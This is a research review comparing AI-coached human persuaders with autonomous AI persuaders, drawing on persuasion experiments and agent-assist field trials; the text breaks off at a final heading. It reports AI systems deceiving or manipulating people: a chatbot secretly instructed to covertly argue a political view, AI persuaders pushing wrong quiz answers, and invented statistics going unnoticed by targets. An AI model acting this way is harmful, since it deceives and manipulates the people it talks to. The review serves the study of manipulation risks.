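# AI-coached human persuaders and autonomous AI persuaders: which scales manipulation more

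## Two ways AI can multiply manipulation

Persuasion is any attempt to use communication to change what a person believes or does. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or impairing the person's reasoning, for example through deception. An AI system can increase the amount of either by holding the conversation itself or by telling a human what to say. Both are already common in commerce, where some companies use chatbots to sell products and others buy software that advises their salespeople.

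A customer who is close to buying car insurance over the phone might ask whether her premium will go up if she has an accident. A seller working alone may have to search the company's product database while she waits. *Enterprise Sales Copilot* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that such searches took 25 to 65 seconds in an internal study at the software company Salesforce.

The seller could also use the tool that Qiu and colleagues built. It transcribes the call as it happens and passes the last minute or so to a language model, which picks out any question about the products. The tool looks up the answer and puts a card of two to four sentences on the seller's screen, on average 2.8 seconds after the question. For this customer, the card might show that an accident she causes would raise her premium by 20 to 40%, and that an add-on for $5 a month waives the first increase. The seller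 can read the card aloud, reword it or ignore it, and the customer hears only the seller.

The company could also replace the seller with an AI system that answers the phone, explains the add-on and asks for the sale.

In all three versions the customer is the target, the person someone tries to persuade. An AI system that talks to her on its own is an autonomous persuader, and a human who talks to her with help from an AI system is a coached persuader. Qiu and colleagues' tool shows how coaching works, but they timed it on 20 test questions and did not measure whether sellers who used it sold more.

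AI can coach a persuader between conversations or in real time, by suggesting what to say while the persuader is talking to the target. Commercial software that does this for service and sales staff is called an agent-assist tool. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied one at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. Only the worker could see the tool's suggestions, and the worker could send one with a single click, edit it first or write something else. Workers with access used a suggestion in about a fifth of their chats, so a coached persuader also filters what the AI proposes.

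Practice coaching is training or feedback before or after the conversation. *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (2025) tested a prototype that advises employees and lets them rehearse asking for a raise, a promotion or time off. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave champion debaters a more demanding version, in which they could chat with the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. The debaters then went back to persuading people without the AI and with copying and pasting disabled, so they could use only what they had absorbed and could type in time. A result about practice coaching therefore cannot settle what real-time coaching would do, because a seller who can read the AI's suggestions on a screen during the conversation doesn't have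 to remember them.

### Persuasion, manipulation and what researchers can measure

The definition of manipulation above follows a distinction drawn by researchers at Google DeepMind. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) treats both rational persuasion and manipulation as forms of persuasion. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, while manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade the target's decision-making. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) keeps the distinction and describes manipulation as a process that bypasses the target's capacity to reason.

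On the insurance call, a true statement about the add-on is rational persuasion. If the card instead tells the seller to warn that the price expires tonight, when it does not, that is manipulation, since false urgency is one of eight manipulative cues that Akbulut and colleagues count in a model's replies. The seller may well believe the line, but El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulation by what the AI generates and its likely effect, so the line is still manipulative under their definition. They explicitly include AI text that one person can use word for word on another, but exclude general information about how to become more persuasive, and therefore much practice coaching.

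Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, sorts most accounts into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. It adds that some writers doubt that any definition will work. Most people would call guilt trips and nagging manipulative, but a definition that requires hidden influence excludes them because the target usually notices them. The word "impairing" in the definition used here means that it can cover such pressure.

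Most of the evidence measures persuasion in the broad sense, mainly because honest and manipulative persuasion can lead to the same outcome, such as a purchase. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" for this reason. It records that people changed their beliefs or behaviour, and both honest and manipulative cues may have contributed. Separating the two requires examining what the persuader said, and even then it is difficult. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and shames the client's body in the same conversation.

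The other constraint is ethical. Researchers may not do real harm to their participants, so Akbulut and colleagues used invented investment funds and food supplements, and small bonus payments. Companies that run field trials can observe real payments, but they record only sales, customer ratings and repeat contacts, which don't show how the persuader achieved those results.

Persuasion results are thus a better stand-in for some methods of manipulation than for others. They probably carry over well to plain misinformation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasive impact, which suggests that a persuader who swapped true claims for false ones would lose little persuasive power. The results are a poorer guide to manipulation through fear or slowly built trust, because a single chat about public policy, with a median length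 of 14 minutes, involves little of either.

### Three meanings of "scales more"

To ask which arrangement scales manipulation more is to ask up to three separate questions, and the answers need not agree.

The most obvious way AI can multiply manipulation is by making each conversation more likely to succeed. The natural measure is the success rate, the share of conversations in which the target does what the persuader wants. Experiments on political opinions mostly use the average shift in agreement on a 0–100 scale instead, in percentage points (pp). With either measure, the comparison is between an AI that talks to the target directly and a human who gets help from the same AI and may improve on that help, garble it or not use it.

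"Scales more" can also mean more conversations per hour or per dollar. A coached seller still has to be on the phone. Qiu and colleagues estimate that their tool would save up to 1.9 hours over a day of 20 calls, if each customer asked ten product questions. A seller who spent that time on further calls in an eight-hour day could fit in about 30% more. That is useful to an employer, but the seller's working hours still limit the number of calls. How many conversations an autonomous persuader can hold at once depends on how much computing its owner pays for.

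An AI persuader can match human persuaders' success rate at a small fraction of the cost. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026), a study by the company behind the AI sales agent Javo, compared the agent with the human chat staff of 20 websites. Among visitors who used the chat, 11.26% of those who chatted with the AI became customers or sales leads, against 11.20% of those who chatted with a human. Each AI conversation cost 1.8% as much as a human one, so a dollar spent on AI conversations yielded about 56 times as many conversions.

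Throughput is how much content a persuader produces in a given time, and reach is how many targets the persuader can get into conversation in that time. An AI system that writes a million opening messages a day has vast throughput but almost no reach if filters block the messages or nobody replies. Hackenburg and colleagues note this limit on their own results, since platforms that verify users' identities may keep a very persuasive AI away from the people it is supposed to persuade.

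Finally, scale can mean that more people are able to persuade well. At Alibaba, the workers with the lowest earlier ratings gained the most from the tool, while the top fifth received worse ratings afterwards and saw more customers come back with the same problem. These workers were handling refunds and deliveries rather than selling, so the comparison is loose. If it holds, real-time coaching would help unskilled swindlers a lot and skilled ones only a little. An autonomous persuader widens access differently, because someone with no talent for persuasion can run one without getting any better at talking to people. Coaching can also help someone the target already knows, such as a colleague or relative, whom a chatbot could not easily replace.

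### Measuring the gain: uplift and synergy

Two ratios make the per-conversation comparison exact. Both come from Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, who propose them for experiments that test a human alone, an AI alone and a human with AI on the same task. The uplift ratio compares the assisted human with the unassisted one:

U = (human with AI) / (human alone)

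The synergy ratio compares the assisted human with whichever of the two does better alone:

S = (human with AI) / max(human alone, AI alone)

A U of 1 means the AI did not change the human's performance, and a U of 2 means the AI doubled it. An S above 1 means the human and AI together performed better than either did alone.

Suppose a human seller closes 10% of calls, the same human with real-time coaching closes 11%, and an AI seller closes 12%. Then U = 11/10 = 1.10 and S = 11/12 ≈ 0.92. Coaching lifts the human's results by a tenth, but a company that cared only about sales per call would still do better to let the AI make the calls.

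When the AI alone beats the human alone, S equals U multiplied by the human's rate and divided by the AI's. In the example, the coached seller would outperform the AI alone only if U were above 12/10, or 1.20. If the AI had closed only 8% of calls, the same coached seller would have had an S of 1.10 and been the best option. A high U is therefore not enough to determine which arrangement is more effective per conversation without a measurement of the AI working alone on the same task.

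If the human alone scores zero, U is infinite, which Vaccaro, Song and colleagues treat as a warning that the AI has given someone a new ability. This will be rare in persuasion, where almost anyone succeeds now and then, though a fraudster who does not speak the target's language would be an exception. The researchers also value U because it has no unit, so it can be compared across tasks and measures. The numbers can be compared, but a U of 1.3 in calls per day is a different achievement from a U of 1.3 in success rate, and a tool can have one without the other.

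Humans working with AI usually produce a U above 1 and an S below 1. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 420 papers on humans working with generative AI. On average, the human with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than the human alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by the same researchers, found the same pattern with mostly older kinds of AI. The 0.35 shortfall in *AutoAnalysis* is based on only 171 of its 1,955 comparisons, because the rest didn't test the AI alone. Results also differed so much between experiments that the average is a weak guide to any particular task. An exploratory finding relevant to coaching was that pairs did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the work. On a sales call, for example, the AI could supply facts while the human does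 the talking and manages the relationship.

### The case for each answer

The argument for automation starts with AI's ability to persuade. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI shifted opinions more than champion debaters did, even after the debaters had trained against it. An autonomous persuader is also cheap to run and needs no human workers, whose shortage has long limited fraud and influence campaigns.

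Coaching may scale manipulation more because a human persuader can bring the AI's material to people who would distrust a machine or hang up on it, and the target has no easy way to tell that an AI is involved. Tannenbaum cites an earlier field experiment on loan renewals in which telling customers at the outset that they were talking to a bot cut purchases by more than 79.7%.

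## Persuasion experiments with AI, experts and coached experts

The best evidence on how AI compares with skilled human persuaders comes from four experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between October 2025 and May 2026. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 targets. The researchers preregistered each one, filing their hypotheses and main analyses before collecting data.

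In the first three experiments, targets rated their agreement with a position on British public policy, chatted by text with a persuader who argued for it, and then rated it again. The persuader was either a human or an AI, and the targets did not know which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. A persuader's effect is how much more the targets' agreement shifted than the control group's. The AI persuaders were leading commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, instructed to persuade by providing information.

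The human persuaders included laypeople, the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, 56 world-championship debaters and 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations. To get the best out of these people, the researchers offered £1,000 bonuses, paid the canvassers £140 an hour and gave them the topics a week ahead, and let the debaters hold about five practice conversations with real targets.

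The AI still outperformed every group, beating laypeople by 8.2 pp, elite debaters by 6.0 pp and canvassers by 5.9 pp. The AI moved opinions by 13.9 pp on average in the first two experiments, so the debaters' effect was a little under 60% as large. Among targets who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

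In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying mainly on stories, the target's values or sympathetic listening rather than facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and the AI's lead over them was 6.0 pp. The chats were short and between strangers, though, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the AI's lead may not extend to persuaders whom the target already knows and trusts.

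In the fourth experiment, targets received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. They increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give, but its advantage was larger in how much the donors gave. These were small sums from a windfall, and nobody has shown that the threefold advantage would hold for gifts large enough to be a sacrifice.

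In September 2026 the researchers contacted the targets again. Among those from the opinion experiments who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after four and a half months. This decay matters less to a fraudster, who needs the target to believe a lie only until the payment goes through, than to a political campaign, which needs the new opinion to last until election day.

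### Coaching the debaters and slowing down the AI

The second experiment is the most relevant to coaching. Forty-three debaters spent about eight hours with a tool the researchers had built around the AI that had beaten them. The tool let them practice against the AI, see what it would have written, and see their own results, which were the first feedback they had received on how persuasive they were.

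Coached debaters moved opinions only 1.0 pp more than uncoached ones (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +2.5 pp), so the true gain may be zero and is unlikely to be much above 2.5 pp. They remained 4.1 pp behind the AI. Subtracting this gap from the earlier 6.0 pp does not give the gain from coaching, because each gap is measured against the AI's results in its own experiment. The uplift ratio U was about 1.1 and the synergy ratio S about 0.7. Eight hours of expert practice is more than most salespeople or swindlers would do, but champion debaters may also have had less left to learn.

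The same experiment included an AI whose message length and reply speed the researchers limited to match those of the debaters in the first experiment.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds between messages | Effect compared with the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | −4.1 pp |
| AI held to human length and speed | 55 | 92 | −4.2 pp |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

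The slowed AI lost 4.2 percentage points and ended up level with the coached debaters. It had the same knowledge and instructions as before, so its lead over experts seems to depend on how much it can write and how fast. The handicap changed length and speed together, so their effects can't be separated.

Practice could not have closed this kind of gap, because the debaters still had to think of each reply and type it. After coaching, they wrote slightly longer messages, 59 words instead of 54, and took 15 seconds longer on each.

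### Counting claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI is more persuasive because it gets more facts into a conversation. They used software to count the checkable claims in each conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 and the slowed AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims on a logarithmic scale accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no detectable difference between human and AI persuaders.

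The targets' ratings fit this account. Slowing the AI lowered its scores by about 12 points for both strength of argument and how much the target had learned, but by only about half as much for enjoyment and for making the target feel understood.

The evidence is still correlational. Nobody randomised the number of claims while holding everything else constant, and a persuader who makes more claims may also be better in other ways. Information may also matter less when the goal is action. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which information-dense conversations did less to get people to act politically. For the donation experiment, they told the AI to focus on what a gift would achieve.

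If the account is right, a coached persuader's success depends on how many of the AI's claims they pass on to the target. Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings, and the unrestricted AI's advantage over the slowed one was 4.2 pp, so each doubling added about 2.6 pp. A human who relayed 24 claims would then close about 60% of the gap. This is a rough estimate from two data points.

In a text chat, a persuader who pastes in the AI's messages unread should do about as well as the AI, while one who cuts each suggestion to 55 words should do no better than a debater. Retyping would be too slow, since a 294-word message takes more than seven minutes at 40 words a minute. On the phone, reading such a message aloud takes about two minutes at 150 words a minute, and few targets would listen to six of them. An AI with a voice would face the same limit, so the account also implies that AI's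 lead over humans should shrink in speech, though Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text.

These are predictions about real-time coaching, which the experiment did not test. The debaters were coached only in practice. They could not paste text, and they could not type while waiting for a reply.

False claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones, and targets did not seem to notice them. Targets' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false, with a correlation of 0.05. A coach that invents statistics would therefore give its user more to say with little risk of discovery, at least within a single chat.

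### Why an earlier meta-analysis found a tie

These results seem to contradict *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), which pooled 12 comparisons of AI and human persuasion from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was a negligible 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favour.

Part of the explanation is that Hölbling and colleagues covered older models. Their search for studies ended in May 2025, and five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. The newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is older than any of the Claude models that Hackenburg and colleagues used.

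The format probably matters more. In seven of the 12 comparisons, participants read a single text instead of having a conversation, and in five of those the text was shorter than 200 words. A word limit keeps the AI from producing a lot of material quickly, much as the handicap did in the debater experiment. An AI that writes a single text also can't respond to the reader's particular doubts.

The human side of the comparison was also different. A single study supplied almost half of the participants, and it compared chatbots with video adverts made by humans, according to Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*. A finished advert is harder to beat than a person improvising at a keyboard. In only three comparisons did an AI and a human each hold a live conversation with the target. Two of these come from a study of GPT-4 as a debating opponent. Noels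 and colleagues report that GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a human in that study, and clearly more persuasive when it had some personal information about its opponent.

Hölbling and colleagues' own analysis found a format effect in the same direction. With the model and topic held constant, AI did 0.49 standard deviations worse relative to humans in single messages than in conversations. I would not rely on that number, because the regression estimates six coefficients from 12 data points and implies that GPT-3 is more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

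### Trust over repeated conversations

The third live comparison comes closer to manipulation than any of the opinion experiments. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question and earned money for correct answers. A persuader chatted with them about each question and pushed an assigned answer, which was wrong about half the time. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the assigned answer, so they had a reason to lie convincingly when that answer was wrong.

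Quiz takers chose the answer Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for on 67.5% of questions, and the answer human persuaders argued for on 59.9%. The gap was wider when the persuaders argued for wrong answers, at 45.7% against 35.4%. Some quiz takers would have got those questions wrong anyway, so the change in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Accuracy fell to 62.4% when a human misled them and to 55.1% when Claude did, so Claude lowered accuracy by about twice as much.

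Claude's lead over the human persuaders started at about 13 percentage points but shrank by about one point with each further question, while the humans' success rate stayed flat. Liu and colleagues inferred that a quiz taker had seen through a lie if they remained at least 80% confident in the right answer. After that happened, compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%, while compliance with human persuaders hardly changed, from 60.0% to 59.1%. A second model, DeepSeek v3, showed the same decline and had no significant overall lead over the humans, although it was better than they were at persuading quiz takers to choose wrong answers.

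Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied the persuader's track record. Participants discussed five reasoning questions with an adviser who was right every time, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed an AI that was always right 67% of the time and one that was always wrong 21% of the time. When nobody told them the answers, the AI that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right did no better. People seldom get such quick feedback in real life; someone who buys a worthless insurance policy, for example, may not find out for years.

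In their last experiment, Jones and colleagues compared AI advisers with human ones. Participants followed the AI 83% of the time and the human 65% of the time, and a good track record helped the AI more. Together with the quiz results, this suggests that people give a human persuader less credit for being right and punish a human less for being caught out. If so, a coached persuader who passes on an AI's lies may keep more credibility after exposure than an AI that lies directly, which would matter most in schemes that depend on repeated contact. The human persuaders in both studies worked without AI help, so this remains a guess.

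### When the persuasive conversation has to arise by itself

All of the experiments so far guarantee a persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) removed that guarantee in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. For eight weeks, some participants used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Others used an ordinary version, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about the same policy.

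Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the corresponding shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points.

The chatbot in the covert group raised the policy in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group's participants never saw it mentioned. Velez and colleagues had chosen the policy because it connects to work and money, and halfway through they added news stories and conversation starters to give the chatbot more opportunities to raise it. But lack of exposure explains only part of the result. Even among people who received the covert message, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words about the policy,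 compared with 212 in the open one, which fits the idea that persuasion depends on the amount of information.

Participants in the covert group were also more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company could make its chatbot argue harder or more often, but then more users would notice the persuasion.

This counts against one form of automation, in which a widely used assistant slips persuasion into conversations about other things. It applies much less to an AI that contacts people to sell them something, since that conversation is about the product from the start. It strengthens the case for coaching in one respect, because sales staff, canvassers and fraudsters already spend their days in conversations meant to persuade, and coaching lets them use the AI's material there without having to create new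 ones. Small covert effects can still add up across a very large audience, and Velez and colleagues point out that a shift of this size could matter in a close election.

### What happens when humans get AI help

Practice coaching has worked better for ordinary people than for champion debaters. In *ACE*, Shea, Kallala and colleagues (2024) built a system that negotiates with learners and then tells them what they did wrong. It looks for eight mistakes that business-school instructors teach students to avoid, such as making a weak counteroffer or naming a price without a reason, and rewrites the faulty lines.

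Shea and colleagues had 374 people bargain over a used car and then over a summer sublet, always as the buyer. Those who received the system's feedback after the first negotiation paid an average of $7,528 in the second, almost 4% less than the $7,827 paid by those who received none. General feedback from GPT-4, without the list of mistakes, made no significant difference. Price bargaining has a few rules that a novice can learn in one sitting, which may be why coaching helped here and not in debates about public policy. The seller in both rounds was a bot, so the experiment shows that people learned to bargain better against software, but not that they became better at persuading another human.

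The closest thing to a test of real-time coaching predates modern chatbots. Zhou, He and colleagues (2019), in *A Dynamic Strategy Coach for Effective Negotiation*, paired online workers as buyers and sellers of items from classified adverts. As they haggled by text, a coaching program used the conversation to suggest tactics to the seller at each turn, such as rejecting the offer and naming a new price, often with a sample sentence. The program predicted which tactics a human might use next and picked those that had been associated with high prices in past negotiations.

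Zhou and colleagues scored each sale by how far the price rose from the buyer's private target towards the listed price:

r = (sale price − buyer's target) / (listed price − buyer's target)

Sellers without help had an average price score of 0.22, and coached sellers 0.35. For a truck listed at $14,500, with a buyer who hoped to pay $8,700, those scores correspond to prices of about $9,980 and $10,730. Coached sellers also closed more deals, 83% against 66%. U was therefore about 1.6 for the price score and 1.26 for the success rate. A third group, who read a fixed list of tips beforehand, did worse than sellers with no help, so advice seems to have been useful only when it fitted the current state of the negotiation.

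The coached sellers made more price proposals and usually softened them with a reason or a side offer. They also tended to copy the sample sentences almost word for word, so most filtered the advice very little.

These are large gains, but the design is weak. Zhou and colleagues advertised the three versions as separate batches of work instead of assigning workers to them at random, so different kinds of people may have taken each batch. They collected 482 negotiations and analysed 300, after dropping the very short ones and six in which the seller mostly ignored the coach. If coaching affected which negotiations ended early, the comparison is skewed. They also did not test an AI seller working alone, so S is unknown.

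Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, did randomise real-time help, but to improve conversations rather than to persuade. They matched 1,574 people with someone who disagreed with them about gun regulation. In some conversations, one of the two received suggestions from GPT-3 for rewording their messages more politely or showing they had understood the other person's point. Users accepted two-thirds of the suggestions. Their partners reported better conversations and more respect for political opponents, but neither side's views on gun policy shifted systematically.

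Argyle and colleagues expected this result, since they had designed the suggestions to change the tone and leave the content alone. It also fits the claim-count account, because the rewording gave the target no new facts. But the experiment does show that an AI can improve how the target feels about a human persuader in real time, without interacting with the target. That would be useful to a manipulator who needed trust before asking for money.

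No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned persuaders real-time help from a modern language model and measured how much they persuaded their targets. The nearest substitutes are a phishing experiment with a human-in-the-loop arm and field trials in which service and sales staff received AI suggestions.

Research on other tasks offers some guidance on what such an experiment would find. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed 106 experiments that tested a human alone, an AI alone and the two together. The combination beat the human alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the human was better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone when the AI was better.

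Two tasks from one of those experiments illustrate the difference. In spotting fake hotel reviews, humans were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%, so U was 1.25 and S was 0.95. In identifying birds, humans were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%, so U and S were both 1.11. Humans gained more from the AI on the hotel reviews, but the AI would have done better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it.

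If this pattern holds for persuasion by text, where AI is the stronger party, real-time coaching will improve a human's results without bringing them up to the AI's, because the human will sometimes replace a good suggestion with a worse one. But about 85% of the results that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled come from tasks in which people chose between fixed options. In tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, the combination did slightly better than the better party alone, but the difference could be due to chance. Real-time coaching involves both creating and choosing, because the AI drafts a message and the human decides whether to send it. The prediction would reverse where AI is the weaker persuader on its own, for example because targets hang up when they realise they are talking to a machine.

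## Field trials of AI tools that assist service and sales staff

Companies have tested real-time AI coaching with thousands of workers across millions of conversations, far more than in any persuasion experiment. Most of these workers handled complaints and technical questions, so the trials are better evidence of how workers use AI suggestions, and who benefits, than of whether the suggestions persuade anyone. A few trials with sales staff come closer to measuring persuasion.

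### How an agent-assist tool works

An agent-assist tool follows a live conversation through the text of a chat or an automatic transcript of a phone call. It looks up facts the worker may need, predicts what a successful colleague would say next, or does both.

The insurance tool that Qiu and colleagues built looks up facts. When it detects a question, it searches 2,490 stored questions and answers for matching keywords. Its language model also writes a database query, which can answer questions without a stored answer, such as how two policies compare. The model then condenses the results into the card on the seller's screen, which also shows the source and a confidence score. On average, detecting the question takes 0.7 seconds, searching 0.8 and writing the answer 1.3.

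In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), the economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied a tool that gave customer support staff suggested replies and links to internal documents. The tool learned the habits of the company's most successful staff from millions of chat transcripts, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research article *Generative AI boost can boost productivity without replacing workers*. Much of what those staff did well was hard to put into a training manual. On topics with too little training data, the tool might suggest nothing.

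In the Alibaba trial by Ni and colleagues, workers sent AI suggestions unchanged about three times as often as they edited them, so most of the AI text that customers received was unedited.

Such a tool spreads the practices used in conversations the company counts as successful. If success means that the customer's software started working again, the tool will spread good troubleshooting. If a sales company trained one on calls that ended in a purchase, it would spread whatever the best sellers had said on those calls, including any false urgency, even if no manager asked for it.

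### More problems solved per hour

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 support workers at a large company that sells business software. The company introduced an AI tool in stages, mostly between November 2020 and February 2021, so the researchers could compare workers with and without it. According to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary of the published study, the tool raised the number of problems resolved per hour by 15%. The less skilled and less experienced workers resolved 30% more, while the best and most experienced hardly improved. The figures of 14% and 35% often given in news reports come from an earlier draft.

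Problems resolved per hour is a product of two things:

problems resolved per hour = (chats per hour) × (share of chats resolved)

Only the share of chats resolved resembles a success rate. Chats per hour rises when chats get shorter or when a worker runs more of them at once. With the tool, chats became shorter, workers handled more of them per hour, and the share resolved rose slightly. Ni and colleagues, comparing the study with their own, describe the average change in resolution rates as small.

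If the tool raises the share of chats a worker resolves from 80% to 81%, the worker must also handle about 14% more chats per hour to resolve 15% more problems per hour. With numbers like these, nearly all of the gain comes from handling more chats.

Some of the other results are more relevant to persuasion. Customers wrote in a friendlier tone to workers who had the tool and were less likely to question their competence by asking for a supervisor. The workers' English became more fluent, especially among those based abroad, and less skilled workers began to write more like highly skilled ones. Workers with the tool performed as well after two months as workers without it did after more than six. A similar tool would save anyone who recruits inexperienced persuaders about four months of on-the-job learning.

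The workers also kept part of the gain when the AI's suggestions were unavailable, particularly if they had followed those suggestions closely. Months of real-time coaching had therefore also trained them, whereas the champion debaters had barely improved after eight hours of practice.

A staggered rollout is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, because managers may introduce a tool first where performance is already improving. The company also began using the tool two years before the release of ChatGPT, so the suggestions were probably much worse than those a worker would get today.

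### The Alibaba experiment

In a four-week trial in January and February 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned 2,895 of its customer service workers to receive an AI assistant and another 3,045 to work as before. All 5,940 workers had been in the job for less than a year. The assistant used the company's Qwen language models to suggest a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. The data include 2.56 million chats from the trial and the four weeks before it, and about 390,000 customer ratings.

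For each outcome, Ni and colleagues estimate both the effect of having access to the assistant, whether or not the worker used it, and the effect of going from using it in no chats to using it in all of them.

| Outcome | Usual level | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | 36 seconds | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Length of the chat | 466 seconds | −1.1% | −4.1% |
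| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.46 | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | 35% | −1.2 pp | −5.4 pp |
| Share of chats with a repeat contact within three days | 38% | No significant change | No significant change |

Comparing chats in which workers used a suggestion with chats in which they did not would give a misleading estimate, because the newer and lower-rated workers used the assistant more. The researchers relied on the random assignment instead. If the assistant makes a difference only when a worker uses it, then

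effect of use = (effect of access) / (increase in use caused by access)

Workers used a suggestion in 22% of all chats, or in 29% of chats on an average worker's day, so the effect of use is about four times the effect of access. Ni and colleagues also checked workers who had access but never used the assistant, 18% of the total, and found no significant change in their results. But a worker who read a suggestion and then typed the same idea counted as not using it. Some of the benefit credited to recorded use may have come from those chats, which would overstate the effect of use.

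The difference between the effect of having access to the tool and the effect of using it matters for manipulation because some persuaders would rely on a coach more than others. A company that installs the tool for its whole sales force should expect roughly the effect of access. A swindler with no experience and no script might use nearly every suggestion, which would bring the result closer to the effect of use.

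Customers rated the service more highly but were as likely as before to come back with the same problem. Ni and colleagues explain that company rules determine which refunds and exchanges a worker may offer, and the assistant did not change those rules. It made the conversation more pleasant without improving the result for the customer. This is worrying in sales, where a customer may trust an offer because the conversation was pleasant.

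Workers who used the assistant also took more of the lead in conversations. They sent a larger share of the messages, while customers wrote shorter and simpler ones, uploaded fewer pictures and more often replied with a brief "yes" or "OK". Customers may have had less to explain because the worker understood the problem sooner, or they may have become more passive and let the worker decide. The chat records don't show which explanation is right, but a manipulator would welcome customers who agree more often and volunteer less information.

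### How much the best workers lost

The effects varied widely between workers. Ni and colleagues sorted workers into fifths by their pre-trial customer ratings. Access raised the ratings of the bottom fifth by 0.81 points and lowered those of the top fifth by 0.28. Repeat contacts within three days also rose by 0.9 percentage points for the top fifth.

The researchers suspect that the assistant disrupted how the top workers handled several chats at once. Workers at Alibaba have two or three chats open at a time, and after the assistant gave them a quick start on one, the best workers seem to have turned to other customers for longer. Scaled to full use of the assistant, the time they spent away from a chat rose by 27%, although this estimate is only weakly significant. Their replies took 9% longer, and customers were 3.5 percentage points more likely to come back within ten minutes. Bad advice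 is a less likely explanation, because the assistant's diagnoses matched the problem about as often for the top fifth of workers as for the bottom fifth, and the top fifth used them in only 18% of chats, compared with 39% for the bottom fifth.

The size of these differences is doubtful, because part of the gain at the bottom and the loss at the top may be luck evening out. Customers rated only about 15% of chats, so some workers landed in the bottom fifth through bad luck and would have improved without any help. Comparing them with workers in the same fifth who had no assistant should remove this effect. But the bottom fifth's ratings rose by 0.80 points in total, and the assistant's estimated effect is 0.81. This would mean that unlucky workers without the assistant did not recover at all, which is hard to believe.

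The slower replies are harder to dismiss in this way, and Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond also found that following the suggestions slightly lowered the quality of their most skilled workers' chats. Those workers still followed the suggestions more and more over time. The tool learns from the best workers' chats, so if they stop working out their own solutions, it will have less to learn from. Real-time coaching probably hurts some skilled people a little. Its effect on veterans at Alibaba is unknown, since even the top fifth averaged only about four months in the job.

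### Tone, speed and language

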